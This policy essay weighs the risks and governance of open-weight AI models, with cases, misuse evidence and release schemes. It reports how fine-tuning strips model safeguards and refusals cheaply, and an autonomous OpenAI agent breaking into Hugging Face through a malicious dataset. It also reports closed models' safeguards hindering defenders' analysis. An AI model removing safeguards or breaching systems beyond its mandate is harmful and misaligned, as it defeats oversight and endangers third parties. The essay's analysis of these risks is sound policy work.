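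Newer methods have done little better. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that simple attacks can defeat safeguards against fine-tuning. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten examples broke leading unlearning methods. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.ai produced the framework jointly. Z.ai has a commercial interest in showing that publication can be safe, which makes the framework's negative assessment of these safeguards more credible.

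The safeguards probably failed because training a finished model changes its behaviour but removes little of the knowledge stored in it. More training can then quickly make that knowledge usable again, because it does not have to be taught again.

The original claims were also too optimistic because researchers had chosen the attacks used to test their own safeguards. A safeguard that withstands many attacks may still fail against one the testers didn't try. *TamperBench* (2026) argues that researchers use such different attacks and measures that nobody can compare their results. To address this, it tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists durable safeguards and realistic tests of them among the unsolved problems.

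For now, none of these methods justifies publishing a model that its developer would otherwise withhold. They may be more useful for a model on a company's own servers, where the company decides who can fine-tune it.

### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI assumed that someone would remove the model's safeguards and asked how dangerous it could then become.

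Wallace and colleagues imagined a skilled attacker who had good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. That budget is at least ten thousand times the estimated cost of the attack on O'Brien's models. The researchers removed the refusals from the larger version of gpt-oss, then used OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods to make it as good as possible at biology and hacking. For biology, they trained it to browse the web and to find errors in laboratory instructions.

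OpenAI's researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, then one of the company's strongest closed models, and with open models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. On tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model already scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

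According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even the altered model did not reach the "High" risk level in either field. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI then published the weights.

Some of the test's weaknesses made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to rivals' open models than it was. OpenAI did not give those models the same malicious training, which could probably have raised their scores too. Other weaknesses made gpt-oss look less dangerous than it was. The testers used fairly simple tools and a small collection of expert data, and they did not try restoring the hazardous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

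The experiment also suggests that partly filtering a subject out of the training data achieves much less than removing it entirely. OpenAI had roughly halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss but not for o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability. Once the company had trained both models to stop refusing, they did about equally well on biology.

### Hacking, where useful and harmful skill overlap

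For the hacking half of OpenAI's test, Wallace and colleagues trained gpt-oss on 264 challenges, but its scores on professional-level challenges improved only slightly, within the margin of error. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints.

The model failed mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches, faults that have little to do with hacking. This was reassuring about gpt-oss but worrying about its successors, because developers are trying to correct those faults to make models better at ordinary work. A developer can leave most virology out of the training data and still have a good programming assistant, but it could not leave out programming or the habit of persisting with a long task. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works only for precise knowledge found in a small part of the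 training data, and much of what makes a good hacker is broader and more widely spread through the data.

Open models have since become much better at hacking and now trail the best closed ones by only months. OpenAI's 2025 result is therefore very weak evidence about whether a developer could safely publish a strong open model today.

### Who runs the test, and when it expires

Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged gpt-oss by its own framework, without outside oversight and against a baseline that keeps changing. SecureBio helped with the testing and the evaluator METR gave feedback, but OpenAI made the decision. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

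In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* noted that public disclosures gave no sign that leading open-weight developers were thoroughly testing their models with the safeguards removed. OpenAI and the Apertus team have since run such tests, which shows that both a large company and a public project can carry out some version of them.

OpenAI's results supported full publication of gpt-oss in August 2025. If the altered model had reached the High level, or had been far ahead of every other open model, the results would have justified at most a more restricted release. Tse and colleagues propose tying full, restricted or suspended release to test results in this way.

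A favourable comparison with existing models is also a weaker justification for publishing a model than it appears. Wallace and colleagues share the OECD's worry that many small steps can add up to a dangerous one. A developer therefore also needs a fixed limit beyond which it will not publish a model, even if a competitor has already published an equally capable one.

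## What happened after powerful models were published

A test like OpenAI's can estimate what other people might do with a published model, but evidence of what they actually do takes longer to gather and goes back only to 2023, when powerful open-weight models first became available. In each of the four releases described here, a single company decided who could have the weights, though the first company soon lost control of its weights.

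### Four releases

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It had tested the models for bias, toxic language and false statements, but not for how much they could help an attacker. Researchers could apply for the weights, and the licence ruled out commercial use. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent, which people download from one another's computers rather than a central site. Meta asked websites to take down copies, with little effect. Within two weeks of the leak, a programmer had run the smallest version on a laptop, and a team at Stanford had trained it to follow instructions for less than $600.

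Meta gave every approved researcher a complete copy of the weights, so it could have ruled out such a leak only by keeping them on its own machines. Two American senators warned the company that June about spam, fraud and malware, but Meta published the next version, Llama 2, openly in July. Just Security's *The United States Must Win The Global Open Source AI Race* cites a Reuters report of November 2024 that Chinese researchers, some affiliated with the People's Liberation Army, had used a Llama model for military purposes. Meta's terms prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce them in China.

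DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, in January 2025. The licence allowed almost any use, and the accompanying paper reported no tests of how much the model could help a malicious user. A week later Clement Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, counted more than 500 models derived from it. The release also caused a panic in American markets, according to CyberScoop. That April, a House committee called DeepSeek's website and app a channel for gathering Americans' private data. People who run the model on their own machines avoid this danger.

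R1 changed ordinary work less than the panic suggested. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody used it for anything of economic value. That is probably an exaggeration. Oversea-Chinese Banking, a large Singaporean bank, was using a DeepSeek model to analyse market trends in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *China's Lead in Open-Source AI Jolts Washington and Silicon Valley*. The bank had built about 30 internal tools on open models and could switch between models. R1 may have mattered more as an example to other developers. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models?* observes that it showed Chinese start-ups how open release could help them attract investors and staff.

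OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, when Chinese companies were winning over customers with models that anyone could adapt. The Trump administration had also just called for leading American open models. OpenAI's misuse testing, in which it attacked its own model, was far more thorough than any that Meta or DeepSeek had published at release. Even so, American models did not become the usual choice. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that two House committees reviewed in 2026.

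Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, 40 times as many as the larger Apertus model. The Wire China reported that within a day of the announcement, K3 had overtaken Claude Fable 5 on a well-known ranking for one kind of programming. Moonshot itself ranked K3 behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Clark suspected in *Import AI 465* that the company had tuned K3 to the benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 beat Fable 5 on their own set of tests, but still preferred Fable for their daily work.

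The eleven days between announcement and publication were the last chance to stop the release. In a speech on 17 July, China's president, Xi Jinping, encouraged open-source AI but also warned about the technology. A week later, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reported that the Chinese and American governments had both signalled plans to rein in open-weight models. Neither government stopped K3's release. The UK's AISI planned to test K3's hacking ability once the weights were public, which would be early enough to warn defenders but too late to influence Moonshot's decision.

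K3's size gives some protection that LLaMA's did not. Even compressed to four bits (half a byte) per weight, K3 takes up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding K3 takes at least 18 of them. The smallest LLaMA takes up 3.5 gigabytes when compressed in the same way. Most people who want to use K3 will therefore need a company to host it, but criminals can also rent enough chips to run it themselves.

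### How far businesses depend on open models

Much of the evidence on business use comes from Congress. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China spent seven months investigating why American companies use Chinese open-weight models and published their findings on 20 November. They obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food-delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

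The committees found that Chinese models had accounted for 41 per cent of downloads from the leading open-model site over the preceding year. On OpenRouter, an online service, Chinese models' share of the tokens used by American companies rose from less than 10 per cent to about 60 per cent in the year to July 2026, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026), a Lawfare article on the House report, says that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, made up 60 per cent of American use in August. The two figures probably don't cover quite the same requests.

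OpenRouter is a poor sample of the economy. Its customers are developers who compare models and prices, so they are more likely than most to choose a cheap model, and its data leave out companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. The committees emphasise that the data also leave out companies running open models on their own machines, which biases the sample in the opposite direction. Nobody knows which omission is larger. Airbnb, one of the committees' examples, said its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*.

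Even a small part of a big company's AI work can affect many people. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, its main coding model, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Fireworks, which hosts open models, processed more than 40 trillion tokens a day in August, which Cloutier and colleagues put at twice the volume of OpenAI's service for developers in late March.

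The main attraction is price. Through online services, American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, although Uren notes that the committees did not work out what it costs a company to run an open model on its own hardware. Constantin (2026), in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights*, reports that the cost of AI models had cut the gross margin of Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, from about 50 per cent to minus 50 per cent by June. The margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on K3, less than two months after Moonshot published the weights.

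Heavy use does not always mean dependence. DoorDash told the committees that it had made significant use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning at least $5,000 in computing and serving costs. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but replacing a model embedded in a larger system might take up to six months.

The committees' chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress eventually provided $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it even if China bans further exports, though it would miss later versions and might soon fall behind its competitors. The chairmen are more convincing when they say that a model is harder to trace than a radio mast, because developers can rename it and build it into other products. They also point out that some new licences require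 large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so future versions may not be as cheap.

### What defenders and attackers did

Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate an attack on itself. Over the weekend of 11 July 2026, an autonomous agent built with OpenAI's technology got into the company's systems through a malicious dataset and obtained some internal data and credentials. To analyse more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, Hugging Face first tried leading American models through their online services, but the models' safeguards hindered the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. It finished the analysis with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also meant it did not have to send the stolen credentials and other sensitive data outside the company, according to SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven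 cyberattack*.

CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* exaggerates what the Chinese model, GLM-5.2, did. Hugging Face's own monitoring system detected the intrusion, and GLM-5.2 helped the company understand it afterwards. A closed model without the usual restrictions might have worked equally well. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users, but applying during an attack is impractical. Hugging Face sensibly advises having a capable model vetted and ready beforehand, though the company has an obvious interest in promoting open models. The attacking agent itself came from OpenAI, a developer of closed models.

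The clearest case of criminal misuse is a series of attacks on South Korean financial companies in late September and early October 2026. *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses* (Park, 2026) reports that the attacks affected seven firms and exposed the information of more than 67,000 people. The security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker used ARTEX, a Chinese-made tool that automatically looks for ways into a network, mainly with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks* (Lee, 2026) reports that the attacker also used Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and an American model, Grok 4.6.

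It is hard to say whether the attacks would have failed without open weights. Lee (2026) explains in *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* that ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. We also can't tell from a model's name whether the attacker ran it on their own machines or through DeepSeek's online service, where the company could have closed the account.

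Other dangers are still predictions, though strong evidence supports some of them. In September 2026 an American AI developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete hacking exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release five months earlier. At an estimated cost of $4,400, testers could reduce the share of harmful requests the Zhipu model refused from about 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent. These results make serious attacks more likely, but the tests measured the model's abilities and did not document any actual crimes.

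The evidence for hidden flaws in Chinese models is weaker. Independent researchers found that some wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. Uren calls the committees' discussion of security risks "a bit handwavy" and reasonably objects that any AI system might have faults that are hard to detect.

Most of these accounts come from interested parties. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, the companies they questioned wanted to look careful, and CrowdStrike sells protection against hackers. The accounts are decent evidence that particular events happened, especially where banks or investigators can check the details. They are almost useless for estimating how often such events happen, because nobody counts the attackers who gave up for lack of a good model or the defenders who used one without announcing it. But even a few cases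 are enough to show that open-weight models are useful both to criminals and to others.

### Who could still act after publication

After the Commerce Department's export order in June, Anthropic switched off its two most advanced models worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Moonshot could not do the same with K3, but other organisations still control how most people reach an open model.

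Hugging Face can delete a model's page or make people apply for access, which would probably deter many casual users. But anyone who already has the weights can upload them elsewhere, as people did with LLaMA.

Companies that run open models for others have more control, particularly over models as big as K3. They can refuse to offer a model or close the accounts of customers who misuse it. Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate* quotes Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, who argues that the important question is who owns and operates the server. That is a good answer to worries about data reaching China, but only if the operator is trustworthy.

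Between July and November 2026, the security firm Dragos put fake passwords and unique web links into about two million prompts and sent them through AI hosting companies. People then used the passwords and links, so somebody must have been reading the prompts. OpenRouter removed three hosts, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. OpenRouter could cut off a bad host once it knew about the theft, but the theft had gone on for months and an outsider discovered it. Some hosts would probably also fail to notice a customer who was planning an attack.

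Large business users can decide how far to trust a model. DoorDash treats a model's answers and proposed actions as untrusted, and checks model files against cryptographic hashes, which reveal whether a file has been changed. Cursor, which SpaceX bought in August, told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk, according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. These decisions protect a company and its customers, but do not stop a hacker from misusing a private copy. They also put little commercial pressure on the model's developer, since Airbnb and DoorDash had never paid a Chinese developer.

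Customers can avoid a model only if they know which products contain it. The public learned that Composer 2 was based on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it. The committees recommend an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. This would let buyers avoid models they don't want and help authorities find the affected products if a model turned out to have a serious flaw.

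## Ways to organise open-source work, and how they have fared

A list of the models inside a product helps buyers only after those models have spread. Other schemes are meant to act earlier, by letting outsiders improve AI tools while someone keeps a check on the most dangerous parts.

### Publishing in stages

In a staged release, the developer publishes a weaker version of a model, watches how people use it, and then decides whether to publish a stronger one. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model it had trained in four sizes, because it worried that people would use the larger ones for fake news and spam. It published the smallest version, with 124 million weights, in February and larger ones in May and August (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). The largest, with 1.5 billion weights, followed nine months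 after the first.

In the meantime, four research institutions studied the unpublished versions, either under a legal agreement or through an interface that gave them the model's text but not its weights. Cornell University studied whether readers believed generated disinformation, and a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. OpenAI's staff watched online forums and found people discussing misuse, but nobody who had written code for it. They admitted they could not see what skilled criminals or governments were doing.

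OpenAI decided each step of GPT-2's staged release itself, but it could not make others delay publishing similar models. A student in Munich and a group of students at Brown University independently rebuilt the model. The Munich student decided against publishing after talking to researchers, but the Brown group published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible. Shevlane's doctoral study *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, finds that staged release depends on coordination. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so its release is poor evidence of whether a delay would help with a dangerous model.

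A leak can also cut the first stage short. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, has taken up the idea for much larger models. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* combines staged release with safety testing and support for defenders. The stages run from a monitored service to full publication, and access widens only when the evidence supports it, SmarterX reports. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company published Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, but held back the much smaller Inkling-Small until it had finished testing it. Basing release decisions on tests is better than basing them on size, since a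 smaller model is usually worse at everything, including harmless work. But outsiders have little information with which to check the tests. Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, found the model's documentation much shorter than American laboratories usually provide.

### Access without the weights

Under structured access, people use or adapt a model through a controlled service without receiving the weights. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms. OpenAI ran GPT-3 this way from 2020. The company allowed some uses, such as picking keywords out of a passage, banned others, such as spam, and judged the rest case by case.

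Outsiders can also improve a model they do not hold. Fine-tuning through a service would go roughly like this:

1. A contributor sends in training examples and explains their purpose.
2. The developer checks the proposed change for safety.
3. The developer's machines do the training.
4. The contributor uses the altered model through the service, and the developer can withdraw it if somebody misuses it.

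Safety researchers could similarly upload a tool for examining the model's internal workings. The developer would run it and send back the results.

Structured access is now the usual way to sell the strongest models. It has kept most of their weights in company hands but has protected their abilities less well, because a customer can train another model on their answers, a practice known as distillation. Shevlane had suggested limiting each user's number of queries to prevent this. In September 2026 American security agencies warned of "industrial-scale" distillation by Chinese firms, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has also alleged that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable, a model behind a controlled service, to build Kimi K3, which anybody can download.

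Thinking Machines' fine-tuning service, Tinker, resembles structured access but lacks its main safeguard. The company's machines do the training, but customers can download the resulting weights, as Arkolith's *Mira Murati’s AI Lab Bets on Models Users Can Train* notes. That is reasonable for models whose weights are public anyway. For a riskier model, the company would have to disable downloads.

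Running a service costs money that many universities do not have. Shevlane therefore proposes a shared hub, a "GitHub for structured access", which would host many developers' models and employ experts to decide who may do what with each one. No such hub existed when Shevlane wrote. The hub is the part of the proposal closest to collective governance, because individual developers would no longer make those decisions alone.

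### Tiers set by tested risk

Tiered release makes the choice between open and controlled access depend on a safety test. In the version that Özcan and colleagues propose, government AI safety institutes would set risk limits and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. The developer would then have to show that its model was safe enough for one of several kinds of access:

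- **Full publication:** anyone can download the weights.
- **Verified download:** only researchers with checked credentials can, as with the medical records in UK Biobank.
- **Sandbox:** outsiders experiment with the model on somebody else's machines.
- **No outside access:** some future models might never qualify for anything more open.

Verified download looks like the weakest of these. Meta's first LLaMA release worked much the same way, and the weights were on a public message board within about a week. Medical databases have a better record, but far more people can use a strong AI model than a stranger's medical records, so people are probably more tempted to leak a model.

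Developers have tried parts of the scheme. OpenAI tested gpt-oss with its refusals removed before deciding to publish it, and the Apertus team records who accepts its conditions, though it does not limit downloads to researchers. In both cases the developer judged its own model. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard in 2025. As one result, they describe how DeepSeek published an update of R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks than Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic had warned might help people make weapons. Those benchmarks did not measure knowledge of weapons, so the comparison is loose, but no outside body could make a better one.

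The Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* objects that a test of an open model could be out of date within days, because people will fine-tune the model and connect it to new tools. Testers can anticipate some of this by fine-tuning the model themselves, as OpenAI did, but they cannot anticipate tools that nobody has built yet. A pass should therefore count as an estimate that is valid only for a limited time.

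### Screened access to biological design tools

Models that predict or design proteins are harder to fit into tiers, because so many small groups make them. In *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools*, Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues (2023) give the example of RoseTTAFold, a popular open model for predicting protein shapes. Training it took eight graphics chips about four weeks and cost around $10,000. It used at most 3.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 1/270 of the reporting threshold for biological models in President Biden's 2023 executive order.

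Moulange and colleagues favour seven of 25 possible measures, including tests for dangerous abilities, structured access, customer checks and shared infrastructure for hosting models. Together, these would let a biologist with a verified identity run a tool on a shared server without receiving its weights.

DeepMind took an even narrower approach in 2020. Shevlane recounts that it gave biologists AlphaFold 2's predictions for proteins of the virus that causes COVID-19, but not the model itself. Releasing only a model's predictions is safe and useful when scientists agree on the questions they want answered, but it doesn't help someone designing a new protein.

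Moulange and colleagues concede that some of their measures are incompatible with open weights, and many of these tools are already public. For the public tools, the remaining checkpoint is the DNA supplier, who can refuse to make a dangerous sequence no matter which model designed it. When the paper was published, there was no public record of anyone using such a tool to cause harm.

### Licences, hosting sites and foundations

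The cheapest scheme for a developer is a licence that limits how a model may be used. It can forbid military use, for example, but the developer has to sue anyone who breaks it. Such licences mostly influence companies with lawyers, which are rarely the users to worry about. Chinese military researchers used Llama despite Meta's ban on military use. Users can also choose a model with looser terms. The Apache 2.0 and MIT licences permit almost any use, and the Manhattan Institute reports that 81 per cent of Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights carry one of them, compared with 29 per cent of American ones.

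A law could instead require hosting sites to check what people upload. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face already uses a commercial scanner called Guardian, which has found vulnerabilities in thousands of models. But Guardian scans for threats to the person who downloads a model. Testing whether the model could help that person harm others takes much longer than scanning a file, so a site could test only a small share of uploads. The obvious candidates are strong new base models and derivatives of models that an evaluator has already flagged.

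Many open-model advocates would oppose even that. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law cannot deal with catastrophic risks if it lets anyone put any open model on Hugging Face whatever the government decides. He is right about the models, though a government could still protect the likely targets.

Foundations have run shared software projects for decades. Volunteers propose changes, maintainers accept or reject them, and the foundation looks after the official version. Özcan and colleagues say that community AI projects such as EleutherAI, a research collective that publishes language models, typically lack release rules and a systematic study of threats. The institutions behind Apertus did adopt a rule for blocking a risky release, so a shared project can have such rules. But they apply only to the official version, because an open licence lets a volunteer who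 disagrees copy everything published so far and continue elsewhere.

### Early access for defenders

According to AEI, a think tank, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from the public in April 2026 because internal tests showed it could find and exploit software flaws. It gave Mythos Preview to the members of Project Glasswing, a consortium that scans critical infrastructure for vulnerabilities and shares what it learns. Such a scheme is meant to let defenders repair flaws before attackers have an equally good tool.

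The head start lasted about five months, until an American developer reported that a Zhipu model was about as good. Five months is probably long enough for a large software company to fix its products, but not for all its customers to install the fixes.

Early-access programmes also leave out defenders who have not joined. Hugging Face was not yet in OpenAI's programme for trusted security users when OpenAI's agents attacked it. According to a legal analysis cited in AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, Glasswing's exclusive membership might break American competition law, and AI companies have a record of overstating security risks to justify restricting access. A public body that chose members by published criteria would address much of this objection.

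### An example: a coding agent that finds serious flaws

Suppose a foundation coordinates several hundred volunteers who improve a coding agent. The agent consists of an open-weight model and a program that lets the model read files, run code and test its work. A new version begins to find serious flaws in widely used software, although nobody intended it to.

The foundation's testers would be the first to notice a rise in hacking ability if they ran every new version through a fixed set of hacking tasks. They would remove the model's refusals before the test, then compare its scores with those of the previous version and the best open model available. The computing need not be expensive. By AISI's estimates for DeepSeek V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, a hundred long simulated attacks would cost between about $120 and $8,500.

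If the version exceeded a limit set in advance, the foundation would hold it back and send it to an outside evaluator such as AISI, which would try to make it more dangerous by fine-tuning it and giving it better tools. A release board would then decide whether to release it. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* reports. A similar mix would suit the foundation, plus people who maintain important software.

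The board would not have to treat the new version as a single thing:

| Part of the work | When it comes out | Who has it meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Better interface, bug fixes, ordinary coding tools | At once | Everyone |
| Summary of the safety tests, without details of the flaws | At once | Everyone |
| New weights | After a second review | Vetted users, through a service |
| Training examples that improved flaw-finding | After a second review, or never | The evaluator and a few maintainers |
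| Flaws the agent has found | After repair | The people who maintain the affected software |

Maintainers of important software would be the first to use the service, scanning their own code. Volunteers could keep improving the agent by sending in training examples. After, say, 90 days, the board would test the agent against newer open models. It would publish the weights if the worst software flaws had been repaired and other open models could find similar ones, unless the agent exceeded a fixed limit on dangerous abilities.

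Contributors whose work was waiting could appeal, and so could anyone refused access to the service. Software maintainers should also be able to appeal if they thought publication was too soon. Since nobody can undo publication, the board would have to announce its decision a week or two before uploading anything. People who took no part in the first decision would hear the appeals.

The foundation also needs a rule for late tests. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an American proposal that would let a developer release a model if government testers missed their deadline. The testing requirement would then depend on the testers having enough staff. For open weights, a missed deadline should extend the wait, but the number of extensions should be limited so that an evaluator cannot block a project by doing nothing.

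The weak point of the arrangement is that volunteers usually work in public. If the training examples are already online, anyone can download the same base model and repeat the last step, which takes one chip roughly a week for a billion tokens. The foundation would have to move this part of the work to a private site as soon as test scores began to climb. Some contributors would probably object and publish their own version.

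### The letter of July 2026

In July 2026 American companies argued publicly over limits like these, after reports that officials were considering banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among the first signatories (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*). OpenAI and Google joined within days, and the list passed 270 companies within two weeks, according to AI Central's *Cui Bono*. It came to include Amazon, SpaceX, Hugging Face, the Linux Foundation, EleutherAI, and Prime Intellect and Nous Research, which both organise training runs over the internet.

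The signatories argue that open weights let small organisations build on advanced models, keep prices down and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They concede that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, as well as shared data and testing tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They favour protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", but do not explain what should happen to a model that fails a safety test before it has harmed anyone.

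Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in a statement published by Anthropic. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that barring American businesses from using them would protect companies like Anthropic from competition without stopping criminals. He asked instead for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

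Both sides therefore reject a ban and accept testing, but they disagree about the burden of proof. Amodei wants developers to test a strong model before release, while the signatories want evidence of harm before the government restricts anything.

They also disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more. In biology, for example, an attacker with a capable model might make a dangerous virus quickly, but a vaccine would take years to produce and distribute. Wide access may favour attackers in biology but defenders in software, where programmers can repair a flaw in hours and Hugging Face has used an open model to investigate an attack.

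### Who gains from limits

The argument that restriction concentrates power predates the letter. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Howard (2023) argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model, any more than a computer, will never do harm. A regulator who insists on safe models must therefore limit the public to a narrow service. The people who run the service keep the full model, which they can alter, study and use to build better ones, so their lead grows. Others will then try to steal the weights, or spend the $100 million or so that Howard thought a rival model would cost, leaving the technology in the hands of the rich and the unscrupulous.

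Howard would regulate particular uses instead, make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and secure equipment such as DNA printers.

Howard's argument about inside access has held up well, since companies now use their strongest models for months before anyone else can. Howard also expected volunteers to train large models together over the internet, which would make limits on computing power unenforceable, but those runs are still far behind. Howard wrote that only using a model can cause harm, not developing it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, so the distinction between development and use is less helpful than it seemed.

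Shevlane had already questioned whether publishing a model spreads power. Publishing lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how others use it, and it may mostly benefit people who were already powerful. Even if anyone can buy handcuffs, for example, it is still mostly the police who can use them to arrest people. This is a good reason to share decisions about access, but it does little to justify leaving those decisions to the company that sells the service.

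Each camp accuses the other of arguing from commercial interest. Closed laboratories benefit if rules slow open competitors, which David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, calls regulatory capture, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). *When AI Safety Becomes a Competitive Moat* compares the prices at stake. For a million tokens of input, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 costs $1.40 and Anthropic's Fable 5 costs $10. For the same amount of output, GLM-5.2 costs $4.40 and Fable 5 costs $50. AI Central adds that limits on chips and distillation would protect what Anthropic has spent on training.

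The signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs the models, cloud companies rent out machines, and Palantir had just announced that it would work with Nvidia to build custom open-weight models for government agencies. But OpenAI and Google signed even though they mainly sell access to closed models, and the tests Amodei wants would also apply to Anthropic. These interests are a reason to check each side's claims, but they don't settle whether open models help attackers more than defenders.

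The blogger Scott Alexander takes a neutral position in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten in August 2026. He finds Anthropic's statement of support for harmless open models ambiguous. The industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, so this support could then exclude all the strong ones.

Alexander doubts that open weights can last but would take no action against them now. The best closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, which gives some warning, and governments tend to react strongly once people have been harmed. Campaigning for a ban beforehand would use up political goodwill and fail. Alexander expects even AI-assisted bioterrorism to begin with small attacks, since most past attempts killed nobody, but admits that such attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so a small one might not come first. A ban after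 the first disaster would also stop only the next model and leave the one that caused it on people's computers.

### Open models in exchange for antitrust protection

The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, has proposed a bargain between the two camps. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors, so that they can cooperate on security and on preventing distillation. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer would give this protection to laboratories that commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation. Developers could then plan around American releases instead of turning to Qwen or DeepSeek.

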